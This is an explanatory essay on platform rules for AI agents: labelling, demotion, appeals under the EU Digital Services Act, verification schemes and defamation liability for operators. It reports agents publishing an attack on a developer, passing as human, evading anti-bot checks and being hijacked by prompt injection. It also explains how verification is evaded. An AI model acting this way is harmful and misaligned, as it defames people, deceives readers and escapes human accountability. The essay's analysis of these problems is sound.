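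Users also worried that people could report someone with unpopular views as a bot to force them to prove they are human. PPC Land notes that Huffman's announcement offered no specific safeguard against this. Reddit could reduce the risk by asking for proof only when an account's behaviour looks automated, no matter how many people report it.

### Demotion

A platform can demote a post because AI made it or because the user hid that fact. Gao and colleagues report that Medium, a site for essays and articles, takes the first approach and keeps all fully AI-generated articles out of its recommendations.

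In May 2026 Meta added an "AI creator" label for Instagram accounts. On 31 August it renamed the label "AI generated profile" and said it would limit the reach of profiles that feature an AI-generated person but don't carry the label, according to *Instagram updates tags for AI profiles* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Instagram Will Demote AI-Generated Influencers If They Don't Clearly Label Their Account* (Bell, 2026) notes that the change did not extend to other kinds of low-quality AI content.

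Both apps tightened their rules on 2 December. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook stops recommending a realistic AI-generated post if its creator has not labelled it, and restricts the whole profile or Page of anyone who repeatedly fails to label such posts. The creator can recover by adding the label or asking for a review. Facebook also introduced an "AI-generated Page" tag, and limits the reach of Pages that regularly feature an AI-generated person without the tag.

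Instagram's December rules for posts are much the same. They exempt cartoons and minor edits, according to Sunnetci (2026) in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*. Images that look real now need a label, whereas Meta's earlier guidance required labels only for video and audio. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, questions whether Meta will enforce the rules effectively, because its apps already carry so much unlabelled AI content.

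This approach gives creators a reason to disclose AI use, because they lose reach if they hide it. Instagram says a label does not itself reduce a post's visibility, but it may do so indirectly. Carney and colleagues found that labelled posts on TikTok drew fewer likes, and any system that favours popular posts would then show them to fewer people.

The profile label depends on who appears in the pictures, not on who runs the account. A photographer who posts pictures of an invented person and writes every caption by hand needs the label, while an agent that posts only text or real landscape photographs does not. Hutchinson expects the label to help users see whether a human runs a profile, but it can do that only when an account with an artificial face is also run by an agent.

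Losing recommendations would hurt an AI influencer, which needs strangers to discover it. An agent that replies under other people's posts already reaches their readers, so it would lose much less. A limit on replies would be a more effective penalty for that kind of agent.

### A network for agents

Moltbook, which Meta later bought, opened as a network where agents post and people only watch. Its operators had to keep people from posting, while the operators of most sites try to keep out undeclared bots. A person could get around the restriction by sending posts through the interface meant for agents or by telling an agent what to write. A test that screens out people is hard to design because a person who can't solve a puzzle fast enough can give it to a chatbot.

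Ning Li's Tsinghua University study, the source of the 54% estimate, measured how much the gaps between each Moltbook account's posts varied. OpenClaw agents check for something to do at regular intervals, so an agent that nobody prompts tends to post in a steady rhythm, and a person's prompts break it. Li classified 54.8% of active accounts as human-influenced because their posting was irregular enough, and 15.3% as autonomous because it was regular enough. The rest fell between the two. The study did not measure how much of Moltbook's activity came from people posing as agents.

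The figure is thus the share of accounts, not of activity, that were counted as human-influenced. It would include an account whose owner typed every post by hand, but also one whose owner occasionally told a real agent to write about religion. Irregular timing can also have other causes, such as an owner switching off a home computer at night. Li's result is good evidence that people steered much of Moltbook, but it doesn't establish that most of its supposed agents were really people.

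People who pose as agents mislead anyone studying how agents behave on the site, and they can blame a machine for what they write. A platform that punished agents more leniently than people, on the grounds that agents can't know better, would encourage people to pose as agents. It would do better to hold whoever controls the account responsible, whether a person or an agent writes the posts.

### What a blocked agent is owed

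The European Union's Digital Services Act gives a "recipient of the service" some rights when a platform restricts them. The Act defines a recipient as a natural or legal person who uses the service. An agent is neither, so TomWikiAssist could not have claimed these rights. Its operator, whether an individual or a company, might have been able to if they were in the EU.

Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a service that removes or demotes a user's post, or suspends the account, generally has to give specific reasons if it knows how to contact the user. Under Article 20, all but small platforms must also give the user at least six months to complain electronically, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the platform can't leave it entirely to software. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to a certified outside body under Article 21, though the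 platform doesn't have to accept the outcome.

These rights cover demotion, so a photographer in Lyon could complain if Instagram mistook a real picture for AI and stopped recommending it. They probably don't cover a mistaken label that leaves the post's visibility unchanged, and companies rarely offer their own appeals against such labels. Of the 13 platforms that Gao and colleagues found labelling posts automatically, only Pinterest and Vimeo described a way to appeal.

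The Act also lets people who reported a post complain if the platform leaves it up. Someone in the EU who was attacked as Shambaugh was could complain this way, and the agent's operator could complain if the platform removed the post. Article 20 doesn't require either of them to use a real name.

Article 20 covers decisions by the company or organisation that provides the platform, but some platforms rely on volunteer moderators. Wikipedia volunteers, not the foundation that hosts the site, blocked TomWikiAssist, and volunteers also run most of Reddit's communities. A European operator might therefore have no right under the Act to complain about a block like TomWikiAssist's, although Wikipedia has its own procedure for blocked users.

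Free appeals can take up a lot of a platform's review time when agents write them. Suppose an operator has 500 blocked accounts, each files one appeal, and a reviewer needs ten minutes to read an appeal and check the record. The platform spends about 83 hours on appeals that took the operator almost no effort, while people with genuine grievances wait. American courts already have a similar problem with litigants who draft their filings with AI.

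Article 23 requires platforms to stop processing complaints temporarily, after a warning, from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. This helps only if the platform can tell that the 500 accounts share an operator. A fluent appeal may also be wrong without being manifestly unfounded. A platform could treat all appeals from the same operator about the same conduct as one case, and ask a person to confirm that they want the appeal to go ahead. It would then not need to investigate whether AI wrote the text.

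Refusing appeals written by agents would be simpler but would harm people who rely on agents to communicate. For example, a woman with motor neurone disease who writes a few words a minute with an eye tracker might tell an agent her views on local transport and have it join a forum discussion for her. If approving every reply exhausts her and she lets the agent send routine ones without her approval, a ban on agents would remove her from the discussion.

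Article 21 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to ensure that disabled people can express themselves through the forms of communication they choose. This supports a disabled person's claim to take part through an agent. The Convention binds states, not private forums, but it would be a strong argument against a law that made every platform exclude agents.

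Appeals matter particularly to people whose accounts are wrongly flagged as automated, because they may find it hard to prove they are human. PPC Land describes a woman who lost her Instagram account this way. She submitted videos of herself but did not get the account back, and she said she could find no way to appeal to a person. Someone who can't easily move or speak on camera would have even less chance of recovering an account, and a test such as X's liveness check could create the same difficulty.

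A user who relies on an agent because of a health condition needs one account, one open appeal at a time, and permission for the agent to write it. A limit on open appeals per operator would barely affect her, but it would stop an operator with 500 accounts if the platform could link them. A ban on AI-written appeals would prevent her from appealing and do little to stop an operator willing to disguise the text. The platform also shouldn't make her disclose a diagnosis. If it lets any user declare one agent that posts on their behalf, the declaration reveals nothing about her health.

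TomWikiAssist's operator had a much simpler remedy, which was to explain what the agent was for, apply for approval as any bot's maintainer must, and accept responsibility for its edits. Although the agent could write a complaint, only the operator could credibly promise to supervise it or switch it off.

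## Verifying humans, agents and operators

On The Shamblog, Scott Shambaugh invited MJ Rathbun's unidentified operator to write to him anonymously. He asked anyone claiming to be the operator to send him a unique key and then post it on one of Rathbun's accounts. This would have proved control of the agent without revealing the operator's name.

People use "verification" for at least three things: checking that a human is present, finding out which agent is acting, and finding out who is responsible for it. Doing one does not accomplish the others. Wikipedia's editors knew that TomWikiAssist was an agent and what software it ran on, but they had only the agent's own claim about who its operator was. A forum that has checked a member's passport knows whom to hold responsible, but not whether the member or an agent wrote a given post. Someone who passes a test for humans can then hand the account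 to an agent.

### Liveness checks

In October 2026 X began asking suspicious accounts to show that a person runs them. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that users can submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint locks. X also plans to let them wave a hand at the camera, which Hutchinson thinks could be less intrusive. X says it may ask for a check after flagging "unusual or automated-looking activity" (MediaPost, *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness*, 2026).

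A liveness check shows that a living person was present when X ran the check. An agent's operator can pass without faking anything by looking into the camera once and then letting the agent carry on. Face ID and Touch ID give X very little information, because the device compares the face or fingerprint with its own stored copy and sends the app only the result. X can't tell whether the same person has already passed for thirty other accounts. It could compare faces across selfie videos, but that would mean building a biometric database that includes many people its systems had flagged by mistake.

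Selfie videos can also be forged. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues warned in *Personhood credentials* (2024) that AI could already produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driving licence and could disguise a person on a live video call. Even so, a check that takes a few minutes per account slows down an operator who runs hundreds of accounts.

### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential is a digital proof that an account holder is human, designed not to reveal who they are. Adler and colleagues require that an issuer give each person only one credential, and that nobody be able to use it to trace the holder from site to site, even if the issuer and the sites pool their records.

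Issuing the credential involves an offline step, because an AI system can't turn up at an office. A state could offer one to everybody with a tax number. Another issuer might accept a passport, since its holder must have gone through an official process to get it. The issuer checks that the person has not had a credential before, then puts the new one on their phone. The credential should expire or need renewing so that a thief can't use it forever.

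The holder then proves to a site that they have a valid credential without showing it. This relies on a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In one common design, the phone holds a secret number that the issuer has certified without seeing. When the holder joins a site, the phone calculates:

pseudonym = F(secret number, name of the site)

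F is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The phone sends the pseudonym along with a proof that it comes from a certified secret. If the holder tries to join the same site again, the calculation gives the same pseudonym, so the site can detect the repeat. A different site receives a different pseudonym, and the two sites can't tell that they are dealing with the same person. A site that wants to allow three accounts per person can have the phone add a counter from 1 to 3 to the calculation, which gives each person at most three unconnected pseudonyms.

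Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, so that nobody has to depend on a single government or company. But if a forum accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential, one person can open five accounts. An operator who wanted three hundred agents to defend the bus subsidies would still need credentials from at least sixty people. Bans would also work better than they do now, because once the forum blocked a pseudonym, the operator could not return with the same credential.

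### Lending a credential to an agent

An operator with money might find sixty people willing to lend their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a site lets people use a credential without limit. People would verify accounts and hand them to AI systems, much as workers now solve CAPTCHA puzzles for bots at a fraction of a cent each. A site can make this more expensive by limiting the number of accounts per credential and asking for the credential again from time to time. It can also bar lenders it catches, but that is a weak deterrent for people who never wanted to use the site.

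Lending a credential can also be open and legitimate. A person could use one to vouch for an AI assistant, and a site could suspend that person's right to vouch if the assistant caused harm. Adler and colleagues argue that this could work even if it were voluntary, because trustworthy operators would vouch for their agents and readers would draw their own conclusions about the rest. This depends on honest operators being able to get credentials easily and being willing to do so. A whistleblower who trusts none of the issuers would have no credential, so readers could not tell them from a scammer.

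Vouching for an account does not give an injured person anyone to sue. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a lawsuit depends on identifying the operator, which a personhood credential alone does not do. If GitHub had required one, it could have stopped Rathbun's operator from opening another account, but Shambaugh still would not have known the operator's name. A badge saying "a person vouches for this account" would have been accurate, but "verified human" would have misled readers if, as the operator said, an agent wrote the posts.

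### Signed requests and agent identifiers

When software visits a website, it normally sends a short description of itself, the user-agent string. The string is only text, so any program can copy the one that OpenAI's agent uses, or the one that an ordinary Chrome browser uses. A signed request makes it much harder to impersonate a known agent. Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, works roughly like this:

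1. The developer creates a pair of matching cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at its own web address.
2. The agent uses the secret key to sign each request. The signature covers the address of the site it is visiting and the time when the signature expires.
3. The site fetches the published key and checks the signature. If someone copies the signature, it fails on any other site and stops working once it expires.

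The signature proves that the request came from whoever holds the secret key. When an agent runs on its developer's servers, the developer holds the key, so the site can identify the company but not the customer who sent the agent. Someone running OpenClaw at home could publish a key too. The site could then tell only that the same key had been used before, but that is enough for an agent to build up a record. The scheme can't expose an agent that doesn't sign its requests and presents itself as a browser.

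A signature is also attached only to the request that submits a comment, so a forum's readers could not tell that the request was signed unless the forum saved the result of the check and displayed it.

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes identifying individual instances of an AI system, such as a single chat session with a model. It compares this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 by a number that also leads to information about other aircraft of the same type. Anyone about to deal with an agent could look up the information attached to its identifier. According to the paper, identifiers are most warranted where a system could have a large impact, for instance by making financial transactions or contacting people.

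Such an identifier could help a moderator connect an agent's GitHub comments with its blog and any earlier complaints. Deciding what counts as the same agent is harder than deciding what counts as the same aircraft. Rathbun's operator switched between models, and the agent could rewrite its own instructions. A copy running on a second computer might start out identical and behave quite differently within a week. It seems sensible to give each copy its own identifier and record where it came from, but an operator who controls the software can discard both.

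### Whether agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Seven had published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that a site could check. Six used strings like Chrome's together with home or local internet connections, which made their traffic look human. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Browser Use advertised that its agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

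These figures describe what companies had documented. Staufer and colleagues did not test how the agents behaved, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments when asked for corrections. Some of the 21 may disclose without saying so in public, so the summary that most agents "do not disclose" overstates the evidence. Even so, a platform can't write a rule that relies on undocumented behaviour. The Index also predates OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and the European disclosure duties that began in August 2026, and it does not include OpenClaw.

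Companies that sell tools for building agents generally leave disclosure to their customers, according to Staufer and colleagues. But a shop that uses such a tool to build a customer service agent may assume that the toolmaker has already handled disclosure.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) describes Amazon's claim that Perplexity broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, by failing to disclose when the agent was shopping on someone's behalf and by sending sensitive data to its own servers. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued.

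On 4 August the federal appeals court for the western states cancelled that order. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's own machine, where the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity and receives instructions on where to go next. The judges regarded the assistant as a tool and concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, so the hacking claim against Perplexity would probably fail. A similar claim under California law failed for the same reason. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had argued for this reading in a brief to the court and called the result common sense.

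The ruling means only that, on these facts, Amazon probably can't use hacking law against the company that made the agent. It does not decide whether an agent must identify itself. Retail Insight Network reports that the judges confined the decision to the record before them and set no broader principles for AI agents. The reasoning may not apply to a product like Dots, which has its own computer in the cloud, because the developer's machines contact the site directly.

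The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case is back in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. In the complaint, Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges and now relies on contract law instead of hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

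Amazon had started blocking Muse the evening before. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had declined a request to leave Amazon out of the product, and says Muse can't see users' passwords. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions they had agreed to.

A forum's terms could likewise require members to say when an agent is posting through their account, and the forum could suspend anyone who didn't. But Amazon's example shows why developers might hesitate to identify their agents. A site can easily block an agent that signs every request, while one that looks like Chrome may get through. Developers will be more willing to sign if sites let well-behaved agents in.

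### Authenticated delegation

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, set out a way to connect an agent to the person it acts for. They extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people sign in to one site with an account from another. Suppose a resident wants an agent to take part in a council's online consultation:

1. The resident logs in to an identity provider, a service such as Google that confirms its users' identities to other sites. The provider issues a token, which is a signed digital record, with information about the resident.
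2. The resident registers the agent with the provider. A second token gives the agent's unique identifier and may describe its abilities and limits.
3. The resident signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and when the permission ends.
4. The agent presents the tokens to the council's site. The site checks the signatures, confirms that the resident has not cancelled the permission, and allows only what the delegation token covers.

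Software can enforce "ten comments a day on the transport board until 30 June" because it can count comments and recognise the board, but it can't reliably enforce "be fair to the councillors". South and colleagues therefore recommend limiting which resources an agent can reach, and writing those limits in a fixed format that ordinary software can read. A language model may translate the user's plain instructions into that format, but the user should check the translation. South and colleagues also warn that people stop reading approval requests when they get too many.

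Rathbun's operator had told the agent to blog and answer comments, so a delegation token would probably have permitted the attack on Shambaugh. The token would have recorded who gave the permission, but that record would have been only as reliable as the identity provider's check of that person's identity. South and colleagues would allow the token to be linked to an ordinary email account, which anyone can open under a false name.

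Agents also pass work to other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes credentials that prevent an agent from passing on more authority than it received. If the resident's agent asks a second one to look up bus timetables, the second can't gain the right to send private messages in the resident's name. The survey also describes a system in which an agent shared by several people keeps its access after one of them withdraws permission, if someone else has independently authorised it. A moderator who wants to stop the agent therefore has to find every such authorisation.

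### Standards

The method of signing web requests is a published standard, and OAuth and OpenID Connect have been in wide use for years. Web Bot Auth, which adds rules for finding an agent's key, is still a proposal. Work on verifying agents is further along for payments than for public speech. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which users sign a mandate for a purchase; a checkout standard from OpenAI and Stripe; and a Visa protocol that lets merchants recognise agents. A merchant mostly wants to know that the card holder approved the purchase, while a forum's moderators may care more about what else the agent's operator is running.

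The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. The same month, its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a paper about applying existing identity standards to agents. The paper is not itself a standard, and NIST's cybersecurity guidance is generally voluntary for private companies, so a finished version would matter most if large platforms or government buyers required it.

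### A pseudonymous agent with an identifiable operator

Operators can also use identity escrow, in which a third party holds their name and reveals it only under a court order. This would give the public more accountability than a personhood credential but less than a real-name rule. It could use the tokens that South and colleagues describe, with a more careful identity provider.

Suppose a nurse runs an agent that posts hospital staffing figures on a local forum under the name WardWatch. She fears losing her job if her employer finds out. She shows her passport to an identity holder, perhaps a non-profit, which gives her a credential containing a random number. The holder keeps a record linking the number to her name. She then signs a delegation token allowing the agent to post up to twenty times a day on the forum's health board. The forum checks the credential and the token, then labels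 the account as an AI agent with an identifiable operator.

| Party | What it knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | WardWatch is an agent with an identifiable operator | The nurse's name and the number |
| Forum | The number, the agent's permissions and its posts | The nurse's name |
| Identity holder | The nurse's name and the number | Which account uses the number |

The agent misreads a document and writes that a named surgeon operated while drunk. The forum can remove the post and freeze the account at once without knowing the operator's name. It can also require the operator to respond and to prove with the credential that the reply is theirs. If the surgeon sues and persuades a court that he needs the operator's name, the court first orders the forum to hand over the number and then orders the holder to say whose it is. The holder should warn the nurse beforehand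 so that she can object.

The hospital might also ask a court to identify the nurse because it dislikes the accurate staffing figures. A judge who finds no plausible legal claim should refuse, and the nurse stays anonymous. The scheme's protection therefore depends on the test that courts apply before they unmask someone.

Escrow deliberately keeps a link that Adler and colleagues want nobody to have, so a single credential cannot offer escrow and also meet the second requirement for a personhood credential. The nurse could use a personhood credential for her own comments, which nobody should be able to trace to her, and an escrowed credential for the agent.

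### Abuse and evasion

The identity holder has the most power to abuse the scheme. A dishonest employee could sell the nurse's name to the hospital, and thieves would have good reason to break into a database of people who wanted to stay anonymous. The holder could split the record between two organisations, one storing the encrypted name and the other the key, so that neither can look her up alone. The holder should also avoid learning where people use their credentials. South and colleagues warn that ordinary identity providers can follow an agent from one service to another, and they suggest giving each service a different identifier.

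Requiring a court order protects the nurse only if the courts are independent. A government that controls its judges can get any name it wants, and one that runs the identity holder may not need to ask a judge. Adler and colleagues point out that issuers can create fraudulent credentials for their own purposes and that a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. Such a government might then run hundreds of "identifiable" agents while preventing its opponents from registering any.

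A dishonest forum could also misuse the scheme by telling members they must upload a passport to renew a credential, and so collect the names the scheme is supposed to hide. Members are more likely to fall for this if they are used to frequent identity checks.

Registration is easier to evade than to abuse. An operator could pay a penniless person to register as the agent's operator, or use a stolen passport. An attacker could also steal a registered agent's tokens. Staufer and colleagues found that two of five browser agents had documented weaknesses to prompt injection, in which text on a web page takes over an agent's behaviour. If an attacker hijacked WardWatch in this way, the records would lead to the nurse, who had nothing to do with what it wrote. The identity holder can name whoever registered the agent, but that name doesn't show who caused a particular post.

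Operators can most easily avoid the scheme by not registering their agents and passing them off as human. Shambaugh noted on The Shamblog that the large AI companies' safeguards don't cover open models run on people's own computers. Registration doesn't cover those models either, unless platforms can recognise unregistered agents and refuse them. Escrow would mostly help with operators like Rathbun's, who may have meant no harm and might have registered if GitHub had asked.

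### Privacy, anonymity and access

Verification requirements most burden people who have trouble proving who they are. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. A forum that required a government-backed credential would shut many of them out. Refugees may struggle to get or keep one. Credentials that don't require official papers could let some excluded people in for the first time, but only on sites that accept the issuer.

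People may also keep quiet because they think a credential exposes them, even if the cryptography works perfectly. Few users can check a zero-knowledge proof for themselves. Their caution is partly justified, because a site may still recognise a person's browser even if it knows nothing else about them. Readers may also discount what people say if they decline to verify. In the United States, a law that imposed such checks on ordinary speakers would also have to comply with the constitutional right to anonymity.

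These drawbacks are a good reason to ask for no more identifying information than a problem requires. A forum that wants to stop one person from voting fifty times needs a limit per person, not names. A forum that wants to keep out a particular company's shopping agent can check for the agent's signature. Holding someone's name in escrow is worth the risk only where an agent could seriously harm someone, for example by publishing accusations that no person has read first.

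Requiring escrow only for agents gives their operators another reason to pass them off as people, but requiring it for everyone would put every anonymous critic's name in a database. A platform could instead offer registered agents benefits such as a higher posting limit or protection from automatic blocking. WardWatch's operator might register in return for these benefits, but an operator planning to harass someone would not, so the platform would still have to find that operator's agent by its behaviour.

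## Who is liable when the operator is known

Suppose a court has revealed that a nurse runs WardWatch, the agent that wrongly accused a surgeon of operating while drunk. The surgeon can now sue her, but he has to show that she is legally responsible for an accusation she never read. This is hard because much of defamation law depends on what the speaker knew.

### The elements of defamation

American states differ in the details, but a defamation claimant generally has to prove that someone published a false and damaging statement of fact about an identifiable person to others, that the publisher was at fault, and that the statement caused harm.

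The agent's sentence alone meets the requirement of a false statement, regardless of what the nurse did. Courts look at how a reasonable reader would understand the words, so it doesn't matter whether an agent can assert things in the philosophical sense. An AI label might persuade a court that readers would not take the sentence as fact, but that argument is weak when the account's purpose is to report facts. A claim over MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh might fail on this requirement, since much of the post was arguably opinion.

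Publication means communicating the statement to at least one other person, intentionally or carelessly. The nurse gave the agent an account and told it to post, so she meant it to publish something, though not this statement. A court would probably treat her as the publisher because she alone decided to put WardWatch on the forum.

The surgeon is harmed whether a person or an AI agent wrote the words, but he may need evidence of the harm, such as cancelled operations. Judges traditionally presumed that accusing people of being unfit for their job harmed them, but the US Supreme Court has since limited that presumption. If the subject is of public concern, as a drunk surgeon surely is, the claimant can rely on the presumption only by showing that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth.

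### Fault

In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not make publishers pay for defamation without fault. A private person like the surgeon must prove at least negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. Public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", which, despite its name, means that the publisher knew the statement was false or published it recklessly. A publisher is reckless in this sense only if it seriously doubted that the statement was true.

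The agent chose the words but has no state of mind that a court recognises, and the nurse had no beliefs about the sentence because she didn't know it existed. Sunstein thinks existing law can handle a person who posts libellous AI output, because posting it resembles one journalist repeating another's libel. A court would ask whether that person knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was. Sunstein leaves open what happens when the AI spreads the libel by itself. AEI adds that a court may have to work out who the speaker is and whether that person was at fault.

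The actual malice rule also gives operators a reason not to check what their agents write. If WardWatch had accused the state governor of drunkenness, a nurse who read the draft, doubted it and let it through would be reckless, but one who never opened the log would have had no doubts. Courts can partly address this, because the Supreme Court accepted deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989). That might cover an operator who switched off alerts after a string of complaints, but probably not one who was asleep when the agent posted.

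### Holding the operator liable

One way to fill the gap would be to make the agent a legal person that can owe damages, but the surgeon would gain little unless somebody gave the agent money. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan arguing that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Rajagopalan notes that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations and Hindu idols have acted through human officeholders whom courts could find, question and replace. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) also separates an agent's legal status from the question of who answers for its conduct. It proposes factors for deciding when to treat that conduct as intentional, and would then attribute it to people or institutions. The remaining proposals differ over when a human should pay.

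#### Negligence in setup and supervision

Under a negligence rule, the surgeon would have to show that the nurse did not take reasonable care in setting up or watching the agent. She might show that she had told WardWatch to post only staffing figures, had done a trial run, and had read its posts every evening. He might reply that an agent reading hospital documents was likely to come across people's names, and that she should have blocked any post containing one until she had checked it.

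Rathbun's operator would have a much weaker defense, assuming the agent had made a false statement of fact. The operator admitted to hardly supervising the agent and left it running after the attack.

This rule has the advantage that operators can avoid liability by being careful, and it is consistent with *Gertz*. But nobody yet knows what reasonable care for an agent involves, so the first operators taken to court will learn what was required of them only after the fact. And if the nurse was careful but the agent made the mistake anyway, the surgeon bears the whole loss.

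#### Treating the agent's acts as the operator's

Employers generally have to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if they chose and trained them carefully. A court could treat an operator the same way. The best argument for this is that a hospital shouldn't be able to escape liability by replacing its press officer with software.

The comparison has a technical problem, because an employer pays only if the employee has done something wrong. If defamation requires fault and software cannot be at fault, the software has done nothing wrong for which the operator could be liable. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether a human with the same documents would have been negligent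 to write the post. Anyone who accused a surgeon of drunkenness after misreading one document would have been negligent, so the nurse would pay even if her own precautions were excellent.

Employers can sometimes avoid liability by showing that the employee was on personal business. That defence would rarely help an operator. Rathbun, for example, was following instructions when it blogged about its work.

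The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, although another page on the airline's site ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada suggested the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

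*Moffatt* shows that a business will struggle to blame its software, but the ruling is narrower than people often suppose. The tribunal found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and did not make companies automatically liable. The airline also owed Moffatt a duty as its customer, whereas the surgeon is a stranger to the nurse. The decision does not bind other courts.

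#### Strict liability

A strict liability rule would make the operator pay for any defamatory falsehood the agent published, however careful the operator had been. The defamed surgeon would not have to obtain the agent's logs or hire an expert to explain them. The operator, who chose to run the agent and benefits from it, would bear the cost of its mistakes and could buy insurance.

English law once came close to holding human publishers liable regardless of intent. In *Hulton v. Jones* (1910), a newspaper printed a comic sketch about a churchwarden called Artemus Jones misbehaving in Dieppe. The paper said it had made up the character, but a barrister of that name sued and won. The writer's innocent intention was no defence. An agent that invents a scandal and attaches it to a real name does much the same thing.

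In the United States, *Gertz* rules out strict liability if the post counts as the nurse's speech. Strict liability would also be harder on her than on a bank, which could pay for an occasional mistake by its agent. If she could lose her savings however careful she was, she would probably switch WardWatch off, and the forum would lose its accurate staffing figures too.

#### Risky agents without intentions

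Ayres and Balkin's *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) proposes two changes so that liability doesn't depend on a state of mind that nobody had. Where a rule requires intention, courts should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires a human to have known something or been reckless, courts should instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. Where the law already holds a human to a higher standard, as it does a trustee, it should hold someone who uses AI for the job to the same standard.

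Ayres and Balkin justify their position by looking at why the law protects speakers who make honest mistakes. The reason in *Counterman* was that fear of punishment deters lawful speech, but they argue that a program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. They add that readers' interests don't change the answer, because a human who defames a public figure with actual malice isn't protected just because the audience wanted to hear it.

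The proposal would make little difference to the surgeon, who only has to prove negligence. But if WardWatch had accused the governor, the proposal would prevent the nurse from winning by showing that she had never read the post, so she would no longer have a legal incentive not to read it.

The nurse can be frightened even if her agent can't, which weakens the argument. She might tell WardWatch to avoid politicians altogether, even when its criticism is true. Ayres and Balkin would mostly keep ordinary defamation law for someone who writes a prompt and then decides to publish the answer. They would also count asking for defamatory material about a public figure, true or not, as actual malice, and would expect users to check what a model tells them because models are known to make things up. If the prompt comes from another AI agent, they would treat the output more like a defective product.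 WardWatch largely prompts itself, so this approach would shift attention to the people who built and configured it.

A court would also have to reconcile the proposal with the constitutional requirement of actual malice. It could do so by deciding that an unread post is not the operator's speech, as the tests based on human choice suggest. The nurse would then have the strongest protection for posts she had read and approved, which would give her a reason to read them.

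| Approach | When the operator pays | Effect on a careful operator |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The operator set up or supervised the agent carelessly | Usually safe, but the standard is still uncertain |
| Agent's acts treated as the operator's | A human who did the same thing in the same job would have been liable | Pays for the agent's carelessness despite good precautions |
| Strict liability | The agent published a defamatory falsehood | Pays for every mistake, so may stop using agents |
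| Ayres and Balkin | The operator acted unreasonably, even where a human speaker would have to be reckless | Usually safe, but loses extra protection when the agent discusses public figures |

For a hobbyist, negligence seems the fairest of these, because it allows useful agents while still holding liable anyone who behaves as Rathbun's operator did. Attribution makes more sense for a business whose agent does work that an employee used to do. The business would have had to pay for the employee's mistakes, and a mistake does the injured person just as much harm when software makes it.

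### The developer

The surgeon might prefer to sue the model's developer, which has more money than a nurse. Ayres and Balkin compare the developer to the maker of a defectively designed product. They would require reasonable care in choosing training material, filtering output, testing, and fixing new problems, and would not let a warning excuse a careless design. Each company's duty would depend on its role, because one may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it as a service. Those duties would be difficult to sort out for Rathbun, which ran on several companies' models.

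*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) shows how hard it is to win such a case. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. It replied that Mark Walters, a radio host, stood accused of embezzling from a gun rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for three separate reasons:

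- No reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT carried warnings about mistakes, Riehl had the real document, and he soon established that the claim was false.
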